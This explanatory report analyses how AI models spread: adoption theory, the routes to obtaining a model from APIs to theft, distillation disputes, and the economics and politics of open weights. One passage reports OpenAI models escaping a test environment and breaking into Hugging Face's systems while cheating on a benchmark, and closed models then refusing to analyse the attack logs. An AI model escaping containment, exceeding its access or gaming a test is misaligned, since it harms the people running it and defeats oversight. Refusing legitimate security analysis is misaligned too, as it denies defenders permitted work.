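The cost of adapting an AI system to one firm's work can cancel the gain. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a model of 414 workplace tasks that computer vision might take over. For example, a bakery might have five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a custom system would cost. In the model, only 23% of the pay for such tasks across the American economy went to work that firms could profitably automate. If suppliers sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the figure could rise to 88%. These estimates predate current agents, which need much less custom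 training, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but adapting a system can still cost a firm more than it saves.

### Horowitz's theory of adoption

Military history has a longer record of organisations that had a technology and failed to use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that adopting a new way of fighting takes both the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change recruiting, training or operations. He calls this adoption capacity theory. In this theory, the money needed depends on the cost of each unit and whether civilian industry makes something similar. The organisational change is harder if the innovation disrupts what the force regards as its main task, or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

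His best-known example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but was so good at fighting with battleships that it used the carrier's aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare but failed. The Prussian case is an even closer parallel to an open-weight release, because every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century. The Prussian army was the first to combine them to move forces quickly.

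Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), but cautioned that it needs adapting. AI is more like electricity than a weapon, so each use has its own requirements. Project Maven, an American programme for analysing drone footage, did not change the jobs of high-status officers and was comparatively easy to introduce. Replacing a few expensive fighter aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be much harder for an air force run by fighter pilots. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects uses that improve existing work to strengthen whoever is already ahead, and uses that require disruptive change to give rivals an opportunity.

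The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Horowitz acknowledges the risk of circular reasoning, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried. He also used the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum on international security, objected that size was a better measure. Ranking ministries and companies by their readiness for AI would be at least as hard.

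He was also writing about narrow systems, each built for one kind of task. He allowed that a system able to work in many domains could give its first owner a substantial advantage, so the theory is less certain to apply to transformative AI than to drone software. But slow institutions remain a concern now that models are more general. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, one speaker worries that American companies will lead in AI breakthroughs while bureaucracy and budgeting rules keep the government from adopting them effectively.

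### Whether organisations or capabilities set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) extend a similar argument from armies to society. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask how institutions could make the testing faster.

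Many heads of AI companies are said to hold the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. A more modest objection, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that much of the cost of adopting older software came from reorganising work around it. A capable agent can use the programs a firm already has, read its manuals and ask a colleague when something is unclear, so adopting one is more like hiring a remote employee than installing a machine. It can also write the code that connects it to the firm's records, a step that 18% of the developers in Mozilla's survey found difficult.

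The main question is how much of the organisational barrier consists of work that an agent can do. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Connecting two databases is a checkable task, but deciding which jobs to reorganise and persuading the people who hold them are open-ended.

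Someone in the organisation also has to give an agent the authority to act, even though organisations may come to trust better models with more. A bank may trust an agent to draft a payment but not to send one, and there is still no agreed standard for when an agent may take a serious action that is hard to reverse.

However, AI can change the world even if some existing organisations don't change. A new firm can build its routines around agents from the start and take customers from an older one that hesitates. The Royal Navy lost its lead in a similar way, without ever being persuaded that it was wrong about carriers. Where newcomers can compete freely, the fastest adopters may determine how quickly AI spreads. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and drug regulators, which face little competition of this kind.

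## Tracing the ways an actor can get a model

An organisation with money, chips and engineers still needs a model. It can get one by at least six routes, which differ mainly in how much the holder can do without someone else's permission. Outsiders' access to GPT-3-like models moved from the most restricted route to a much freer one in little more than two years.

### From GPT-3's API to a public download

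OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the weights. Customers could use the model through an API and fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples), but they couldn't examine its internals or run it on their own machines. OpenAI also reviewed what customers built, monitored their use and limited how fast they could generate text.

Several groups wanted those freedoms enough to spend millions of dollars on similar models. Meta built its replica of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in 78 days, including 33 days of training. It scored an average of two percentage points below GPT-3 on 14 tests. In May 2022 Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied and had relevant publications. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people were eligible, with a 90% interval of 200 to 3,000. BigScience trained BLOOM with €3 million from French research agencies, and in July it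 put the weights online for anyone to download.

Before May 2022, a group that wanted the weights of such a model had to build one, but by July it could download them. How far a model spreads therefore depends less on what a typical actor can afford than on whether one capable actor will pay to build the model and then share it.

The table lists the six routes in rough order of the control they give.

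| Route | What the holder can do | Main cost | Who can block it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's API | Use the model under monitoring; fine-tune it if the maker allows | Fee per token | The maker or its government | Yes, within hours |
| Another company's hosted copy of an open-weight model | The same, but out of the maker's sight and with a choice of hosts | Fee per token | The host, the maker through its licence, governments | Only one host at a time |
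| Downloaded weights | Run, fine-tune, copy and pass on the model unmonitored | Chips and staff | The maker, by not releasing them | No |
| A model distilled from another | Anything, with a new model that has some of the original's skills | Training, plus the original's outputs | The original's maker, in part | No, but the maker can cut off further outputs |
| An independent replica | Anything, including building a successor | The whole cost of development | Chip suppliers and governments | No |
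| Stolen or leaked weights | Anything the original can do, with no lawful right to it | The theft, then chips and staff | The maker, through its security | No |

### Access that someone else can end

Customers who use a model through an API can lose access quickly, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. The company had just released Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the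 Commerce Department had sent the order.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but disputed that the weakness was serious. The government lifted the restrictions late on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A business that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model for more than two weeks, though customers had done nothing wrong.

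An API customer also can't avoid monitoring. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable use for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Fable is also expensive, at $50 per million output tokens compared with $15 for Kimi K3, according to Fortune (2026).

A hosted copy of an open-weight model gives the user a little more independence. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, when Moonshot released the model's weights on July 27. Each host can read its customers' prompts and turn customers away, but Moonshot can't see those prompts, and a customer banned by one host can try another. Most hosts initially charged the same price as Moonshot.

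### Weights on one's own machines

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 allows anyone who downloads the model to copy, fine-tune, share and sell it, subject to some conditions for large businesses. The text does not let Moonshot withdraw this permission from someone who keeps to the terms. Even if it did, Moonshot would have no practical way to delete the copies. An order like the one of June 12 could stop Moonshot's API and perhaps some hosts, but a model on a private server would keep working.

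Someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it to make new products. Cursor, which makes coding tools, used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent Composer 2. A malicious holder can also train a model to stop refusing requests, and no host would be able to notice.

### The distillation allegations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and they can also distil other companies' open models. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is about distilling closed models against their makers' terms.

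Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, each "with high confidence". None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks.

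The US government has made similar accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, wrote to federal agencies about "industrial-scale" copying by actors based mostly in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On July 22, six days after Moonshot unveiled K3, he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, he did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not answer the publication's request for comment.

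The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded" in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's commerce ministry said that the United States had no actual evidence and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines is a public example, but the Chinese complaint of a double standard overlooks that Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5, whereas Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all.

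More accusations followed in September. American agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory, and OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had also distilled its models on a large scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The February allegations are the most detailed, but they rest on account records that only Anthropic holds, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. The claim about Fable and K3 is weaker. Anthropic released Fable on June 9, withdrew it three days later and could not restore it until the end of the month, so it was public for less than three weeks before K3's launch on July 16. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* concludes from the timing that Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. Moonshot may still have learned from earlier Claude models, since Anthropic dates the 3.4 million exchanges to before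 Fable existed.

### How much distillation saves

The outputs cost little compared with training. If an exchange yields 2,000 output tokens on average, the 16 million exchanges in the February allegations would contain 32 billion output tokens. Those would cost $1.6 million even at Fable's later price, plus the charge for prompts. Pre-training a model like K3 would cost $27 million to $126 million in the earlier example. Distillation doesn't remove that expense, because the student model must already be capable before it can learn much from a stronger model's answers.

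A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows the usual division of labour. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a base model Alibaba had already paid for. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes the project in its account of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

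Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, thinks outside examples help most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, because they give it a starting point. The developer still has to produce and filter more examples, then improve the model through extensive reinforcement learning. As that last stage has grown, it has contributed more of a model's final ability, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. He also argues that nobody could afford to use Fable as a teacher throughout reinforcement learning, since a trillion tokens would cost $50 million at $50 per million tokens.

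He calls the number of samples that DeepSeek and others took very small, and says a typical training set has around a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are small by that measure. MiniMax's 13 million are harder to dismiss as small, although a coding agent may need dozens of exchanges for one task. At 30 exchanges per task, they would cover about 430,000 tasks.

K3's results also suggest that imitation isn't the whole explanation. It topped a coding leaderboard run by the evaluation company Arena, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to The Information. Arena's chief executive said that this challenged the view that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model can't easily surpass another just by copying its answers. But leaderboards measure particular skills, and the US State Department warned in an April cable that distilled models can match the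 original on selected benchmarks without matching its full performance. Moonshot said that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

One sign that people inside the industry thought distillation useful is that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026). Anthropic makes a much stronger claim, that the rapid advances of the companies it accused depend "in significant part" on American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observes that neither Anthropic's figures nor the September advisory measures the practice's role in Chinese AI. On the present evidence, distillation shortens part of the later training, and the developer must still pay for most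 of the rest.

The developer of a closed model can make distillation harder by closing accounts, but it can't take back what the student model has already learned. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them gets those skills too. Anthropic warns that the original model's safeguards are unlikely to carry over.

### Building a replica

Building an independent replica costs more than any other route, but the cost falls as other groups publish what they know. OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, its own code for training large language models, in 2019. A 2021 paper then showed how to use that code efficiently at a much larger scale. Meta, BigScience and the volunteer group EleutherAI all built on it. EleutherAI paid nothing for the compute for its 20-billion-parameter model, because the cloud company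 CoreWeave lent it chips to test them. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the process in which each tool, dataset or partial copy that one group releases makes the next group's work easier, until actors who could not have built the original can build something close to it.

The maker of the original model can slow a cascade by publishing less, but can't control what others publish. Only those who control the supply of chips can block a determined and well-funded replicator. A replicator that succeeds also gains a team that knows how to train the next model, which it wouldn't get by downloading or stealing one.

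### Theft and leaks

Cottier looked for real thefts of AI models in 2022 and found none. The closest case he heard of was an exercise in which Microsoft's own security testers used deceptive messages to obtain a model. Any researcher with an approved copy of OPT-175B could also pass it on, and he was only 60% confident that nobody had.

Something very similar happened to LLaMA, Meta's next family of models. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases, the weights leaked after the developer had given them to outsiders. A company that keeps the only copies removes this risk, but still has to guard against hackers and its own staff.

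In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 distinct kinds of attack on model weights and defined five levels of security according to the attacker each should withstand. These range from amateurs to the most capable states carrying out their top-priority operations. They recommended that developers keep the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access to them and set up programmes against insider threats.

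The size of a modern model makes its weights somewhat easier to protect. A 1.56-terabyte file, the size of K3's, takes about three and a half hours to move over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes 144 days. A busy service can't apply a limit this tight everywhere, because it has to send answers to its customers, but text takes up very little space compared with weights.

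A successful thief gets the original model at full quality and can run it without anyone monitoring its use. No one can reverse the theft, although the stolen version will fall behind as the developer improves its own. The thief usually lacks the training code and data, and still needs chips to run the model. Theft suits states and criminals better than ordinary businesses, because a company that depends on lawful customers would find it hard to sell a stolen model openly.

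### Models for chosen users or for nobody outside

Some makers avoid general release. Anthropic withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its ability in cybersecurity and gave access only to selected partners (Harvey, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, 2026). Mythos 5 went only to partners in a programme called Glasswing, while anyone could use Fable 5 (The Tech Outlook, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). After the June shutdown, the government let Mythos 5 return to selected American government organisations before it lifted the restrictions. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

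Restricted release keeps the API route open for a few customers and makes the other routes harder. A maker with a hundred known customers can investigate unusual use much more closely than one with a hundred million. But each customer can still copy outputs, and an intruder who gets into a customer's account gains the same access.

If a developer keeps a model entirely internal, other actors can get it only by stealing it or by discovering the same thing independently. They have no API through which to use or distil the model, and no released weights to download or host. Anyone hoping to replicate it has no paper to follow and no finished system to study, and may not know that it exists.

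GPT-3 gives some idea of how long secrecy might delay that discovery. A senior member of OpenAI later said that the model had existed for months before the paper came out. Cottier estimated, from trends in computing power and one researcher's opinion, that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than the field would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He guessed that news of it brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, though he thought anything from 1 to 18 months was plausible. If OpenAI had hidden GPT-3 completely, its rivals would probably have built something similar within a year or two. Rumours and departing employees could have shortened the wait, since it is much easier to leak the knowledge that an approach works than to leak a file of weights.

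### Checking that a route is open

A route that exists in principle can still be closed to a particular actor, so tracing it includes checking the licence, where the company offers its service, and the supply of chips.

K3's licence treats users differently according to what they do with the model:

- A bank that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no further agreement, however large it is.
- A start-up that sells access to K3 needs none either, as long as it and its affiliates earn no more than $20 million in any twelve months.
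- A cloud company above that threshold must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, apart from purely internal work. The threshold covers all its revenue, even if K3 brings in very little.
- An app that uses K3 inside a particular feature doesn't count as selling access, but must display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

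The technology blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. It expects Moonshot to take a share of the hosts' revenue, which may help explain why so few undercut its price. American officials may lack the power to forbid a simple download, which courts could treat as a transfer of information, but the hosts' agreement with Moonshot, a Chinese company, is plainly a business transaction. Sanctions could therefore end hosted access in the United States while leaving existing private copies in use. The White House has so far said that it supports open-weight models and objects only to covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

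For an API, the equivalent check is whether the company serves the customer's country and nationality. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a subsidiary can be shut out in a country where other companies have access. The 24,000 accounts suggest that determined users get past such rules, at least until the company finds them. But the order of June 12 shows that a customer in a permitted country can lose access overnight.

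The last check is access to chips, which often decides whether an actor can use a model of K3's size. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* said that running it well takes Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems, which cost $4 million to $6 million per rack. The earlier estimate of $2.4 million for 64 chips covered only the chips. Some actors can't legally buy the Nvidia systems, but location alone doesn't determine who can use them. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

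## Sorting actors by means and motive

The route an actor takes depends on what it can pay and what it wants the model for. A simple decision rule helps sort the possibilities, though boards and ministries don't decide this neatly.

- An actor rents access if using the model is worth more than the price.
- It runs its own copy if control over the model is worth the extra cost.
- It builds a model only if owning one is worth more than the best model it could obtain, by at least the cost of building.
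- It releases the weights if spreading the model earns it more than keeping the model exclusive.

"Worth" includes political and scientific returns as well as money. The value of building depends partly on what other developers release. When someone publishes a strong open-weight model, everyone else gains less by building one of the same quality, even if building costs as much as before.

### A bank and a cloud company

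If each of a bank's 6,000 employees asks Kimi K3 one question every working day and gets a 2,000-token answer, the bank receives 1.5 million answers a year, or 3 billion output tokens. If each answer saves a dollar's worth of work, the bank gains $1.5 million. Moonshot's API would cost it $60,000, at about $20 per million output tokens with prompts included, so renting is clearly worthwhile.

The bank needs a server with eight B300s to run its own copy. At the speed Umans AI measured, the server could produce about 4 billion tokens in 2,000 working hours. The chips would cost $280,000 a year at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, and two engineers at $200,000 each would bring the total to $680,000. Running its own copy therefore makes sense only if control is worth at least $620,000 a year to the bank.

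Protection against a shutdown isn't worth that much to this bank. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). An interruption of that length would cost the bank $74,000 even if it found no substitute. Confidentiality might be worth enough. If the law forbids the bank from sending customers' data to an outside host, it can't rent a model for this work, and its own copy yields $820,000 a year compared with nothing.

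Building a model like K3 makes no sense for the bank, because it can download one. Building would cost an estimated $150 million, which is a hundred years of the bank's gains. That figure is triple the middle estimate of $50 million for pre-training, to allow for experiments.

The calculation is different for a cloud company. Suppose it already hosts K3, but some customers refuse to use K3 because it is Chinese, and offering its own model would add $1 billion in sales. If half of that remains after serving costs, the company earns $500 million from a model that costs $150 million to develop, so it should build the model.

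It is less clear that the company should release the weights. Suppose other hosts would then take half the business and competition would cut the margin from 50% to 25%. The company's profit on each dollar that customers spent on the model would fall from 50 cents to 12.5 cents. Customer spending would have to quadruple to $4 billion for the company to earn as much as it would by keeping the model exclusive. The required spending is lower if the company also sells chips to the other hosts, or storage and databases to the developers that a free model attracts.

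The sales and margins are invented, but a real company has to make the same comparison. The result depends on how much of the money spent on a released model goes to whoever released it.

| Actor | What it can afford | Preferred route | Does it gain from spreading models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs | Billions of dollars of compute a year | Build, then sell access | Seldom, because exclusive access is most of what they sell |
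| Fast followers | Often hundreds of millions a year | Build, with help from published work and other models' outputs | Often, through users, reputation and licence fees |
| Cloud companies | Billions | Host other developers' models, and sometimes build | Yes, if enough of the use runs on their machines |
| Chip companies | Billions | Support many developers, and sometimes build | Yes, because nearly every model needs chips |
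| Firms that use AI | An API bill, or a few servers | Rent, with private copies for sensitive work | They gain from other developers' releases |
| Governments | From a few servers to billions | Rent for ordinary work, run or build for sensitive work | It depends on whether they want to help their own industry or restrict rivals |
| Universities and public consortia | Grants and time on public supercomputers | Download, and sometimes build together | Yes, because others can check and extend their work |
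| Criminals and covert operators | From a subscription to a few servers | Commercial services, or private copies of open models | They gain from other developers' releases |

### Why some customers leave the API

Cottier expected most actors to use models through someone else's API, because the host handles the set-up and maintenance. He thought some might not, because the model may have no API, the host may restrict its use, or they may want to become developers or avoid being monitored. Models often had no API in 2022. DeepMind, for example, had described its Chinchilla model in a paper but offered no API for it.

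Restrictions can obstruct legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the company's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models it could run itself.

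Many firms choose open-weight models to save money. In Gillin (2026), *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, the software founder Dhruv Amin compares using frontier models for routine work to "chartering a jet to cross the street". Open-weight models' share of token traffic through Vercel's gateway, which connects developers to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Developers who use the gateway can switch models easily, so the share is probably lower among banks and hospitals. Much of this traffic goes to hosted copies, not to firms' own servers.

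### Who gains by giving weights away

A leading lab sells a model that nobody else has. Anthropic could hardly charge $50 per million output tokens for Fable if any host could offer the same model. Open-weight rivals already make that exclusivity less valuable. In September 2026, Mozilla showed one scoring two points below Fable 5 on an index of general ability, at 30% of the price. But the top four models on the index were all closed, and customers with the hardest problems may pay a great deal for a model that scores a few points higher.

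A fast follower has less to lose. Many foreign firms would hesitate to send confidential data to a Chinese company but might use its model on an American host's servers. According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock service offered models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot before Amazon released its own.

Releasing weights can also win users and standing quickly. K3 received more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face in half an hour, and 张 reports that the platform's chief executive called it the fastest-growing release so far. In August DeepSeek overtook Google in requests on the OpenRouter marketplace. Mozilla's figures also show that seven of the ten models with the most token traffic there that month were Chinese and open-weight.

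The companies' motives are harder to document than the results. Moonshot stressed in its announcement that everyone could download and deploy K3, but that doesn't explain why it paid to build the model. The commercial motive is an inference from the attention K3 received and from its licence, which requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. DeepSeek's pricing is consistent with a similar motive. Less than two weeks after taking the lead on OpenRouter, it raised its output prices between 2.3 and 4.6 times.

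Amazon's release of Ergo on December 1, 2026 resembles the cloud company's choice in the example. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, said customers wanted American open-weight models because they were uncertain about the security, regulation and continued availability of foreign ones. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive systems unless independent evaluators had checked the safeguards.

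Other hosts may download Ergo and compete with Amazon, which charges $3 per million output tokens, a fifth of Moonshot's price for K3. But Amazon serves Ergo on its own Trainium chips, with a faster mode that relies on another specialised Amazon chip, so the free model gives developers a reason to try Amazon's hardware. Amazon also had less to gain from keeping Ergo exclusive than the makers of the best closed models have from keeping theirs. Ergo trailed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's own coding test, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

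Nvidia has the most direct interest in plentiful models. According to 张, its data-centre business brought in $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. Nvidia earns this money whichever models its customers run. In September 2026 it paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main place to download open models.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

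American companies argued publicly for open weights in a letter dated July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the shock of K3's launch. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories, and Google and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic did not sign. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

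The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They said competition would lower prices and customers could avoid depending on a single supplier. They also argued that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models they can inspect and adapt, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledged that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still asked the government to expand access to compute and avoid premature restrictions.

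Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression, a danger that doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights.

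He also feared cyberattacks and biological attacks. Open weights may increase this risk because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them, but he saw no point in banning American businesses from using them, since those businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks. Instead he proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

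The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had cybersecurity in mind, where a defender can use a model to find and repair flaws. Amodei's example was biology, where a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while developing a defence would take years. Both could be right about their own example, in which case a general rule for open weights would be worse than testing each model for particular dangers, which Amodei proposed and the signatories' call for evaluation doesn't rule out.

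Each position also serves the interests of the people who hold it. Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights. Chip and cloud companies sell more when models are plentiful, while free models put pressure on Anthropic's prices. The measures Amodei supports against chip sales and distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. However, he says he has supported them consistently, and compulsory tests would apply to Anthropic too.

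OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by income, since it sells mostly closed models. It gave up little by signing, because the letter obliges nobody to release anything. Its president, Greg Brockman, had also told journalists the day before the letter that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

The Next Web found that the letter's signatories used much the same reasoning as Anthropic had in its complaint about the June order. Anthropic had argued that other models already had the capability in question, so restricting Fable 5 removed it only from people who follow the rules. This reasoning is a strong objection to a ban, but Amodei opposed one. The cases also differ because the government could restore Fable 5, but a developer can't recall published weights. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

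### Governments that want a model of their own

South Korea's plans are a good test of the decision rule. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government proposes to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, even though it can download those models for free. About 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs, and the rest would buy training data. The GPU budget works out to about $289,000 per GPU, so it presumably covers much more than the chips.

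The rule implies that Korea values ownership very highly. The science ministry cites national security, and its vice minister said global competition had changed since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. Anthropic gave that model only to selected partners, so a country that relies on public releases can no longer assume it will get the best models. The government also plans to take an equity stake so that the public shares any returns. Parliament still has to approve the 2027 budget in December, and The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model starting next* says the ministry could choose a developer as early as February.

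Canada is buying a share in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments, and in October 2026 it committed up to C$1.6 billion to the company. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Canada was "not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else" (Global News, *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*). The government's stated aims include control over sensitive data. Industrial policy also explains part of the investment, since Cohere promised at least 1,000 technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure in Canada (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026).

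Demand for national models already existed before the order against Fable 5, but the order strengthened it. Four days before the order, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the British company Cosine had signed up BT, HSBC and BAE to help build a model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. India was already planning a larger AI budget. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reported that the order disrupted Indian companies that had begun building on Anthropic's models, and that a senior official said the government would raise the issue of access through diplomatic channels. In Britain, Baroness Kidron asked the government in the House of Lords whether dependence on American companies had become a security weakness, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts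 AI sovereignty calls*.

Some people who want independence don't want to pay for a frontier model. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged organisations to adopt smaller Indian and Chinese open models. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026), he said he would not want the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on the problem. Mint's opinion article *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* argues that India needs systems that run on Indian soil and that no foreign order can disable, rather than its own equivalent of Claude.

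A rough insurance calculation supports them. A country that gains $50 billion a year from foreign models and faces a 5% chance each year of losing them for a whole year has an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year, enough to make Korea's investment look reasonable. But if a downloaded model could preserve 80% of the benefit, the expected loss would fall to $500 million a year. Keeping a private copy costs far less than building a model and protects against a shutdown, but it doesn't stop foreign developers from keeping their next models to themselves, which seems to be Korea's greater worry.

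### Universities and public consortia

Universities can rarely afford a frontier training run, but they can apply for public computing time and pool their staff. They want model weights because an API doesn't let them examine a model's internals or repeat an experiment on the same version. EleutherAI argued that open access to weights was critical for AI safety research.

Mozilla describes two projects that a company interested only in sales would not find worthwhile. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Such groups have little revenue to lose by releasing their work, and others can check and extend what they publish. But they may not want to share everything. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that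 keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

### Covert users

Covert operators have a reason to run their own models, since an API provider can read their requests and close their accounts. CopyCop, a Russian influence network that publishes fake news websites, runs uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. Writing passable false articles doesn't require a frontier model. The larger of the original Llama 3 models has 70 billion parameters, which take up 35 GB at 4 bits each, so it fits on one data-centre GPU.

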